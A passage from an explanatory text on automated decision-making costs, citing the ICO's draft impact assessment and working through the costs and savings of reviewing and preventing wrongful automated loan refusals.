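The draft impact assessment from the UK regulator, the ICO, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), estimates that reading the new guidance will cost each organisation £111. The total is about £4.9 million for the roughly 44,000 UK businesses it estimates use automated decision-making. It lists record keeping and handling requests as ongoing costs but does not estimate their size, and attributes them mainly to the law rather than the guidance.

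If each of the 186 requests takes an hour, the lender spends about €8,900 a month on them at the earlier rate of €8 for ten minutes, or €248 for each corrected refusal. Each correction saves an applicant €450, which is the €600 loss minus €5 a day for 30 days of waiting, so the 36 corrections save applicants €16,200.

With the review button and 600 requests, the cost would rise to €28,800 and exceed the benefit. A ten-minute first check could limit the cost by reserving the full hour for requests that might succeed. If the first check rejects people merely because they explain themselves badly, it will again favour confident applicants.

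Repairing a fault is worth more than correcting its results one at a time. On the earlier figures, a wrongful refusal costs the applicant about €530 on average when nobody approves refusals in advance. Preventing 60 wrongful refusals a month therefore saves applicants about €32,000 a month, including people who would never have made a request.
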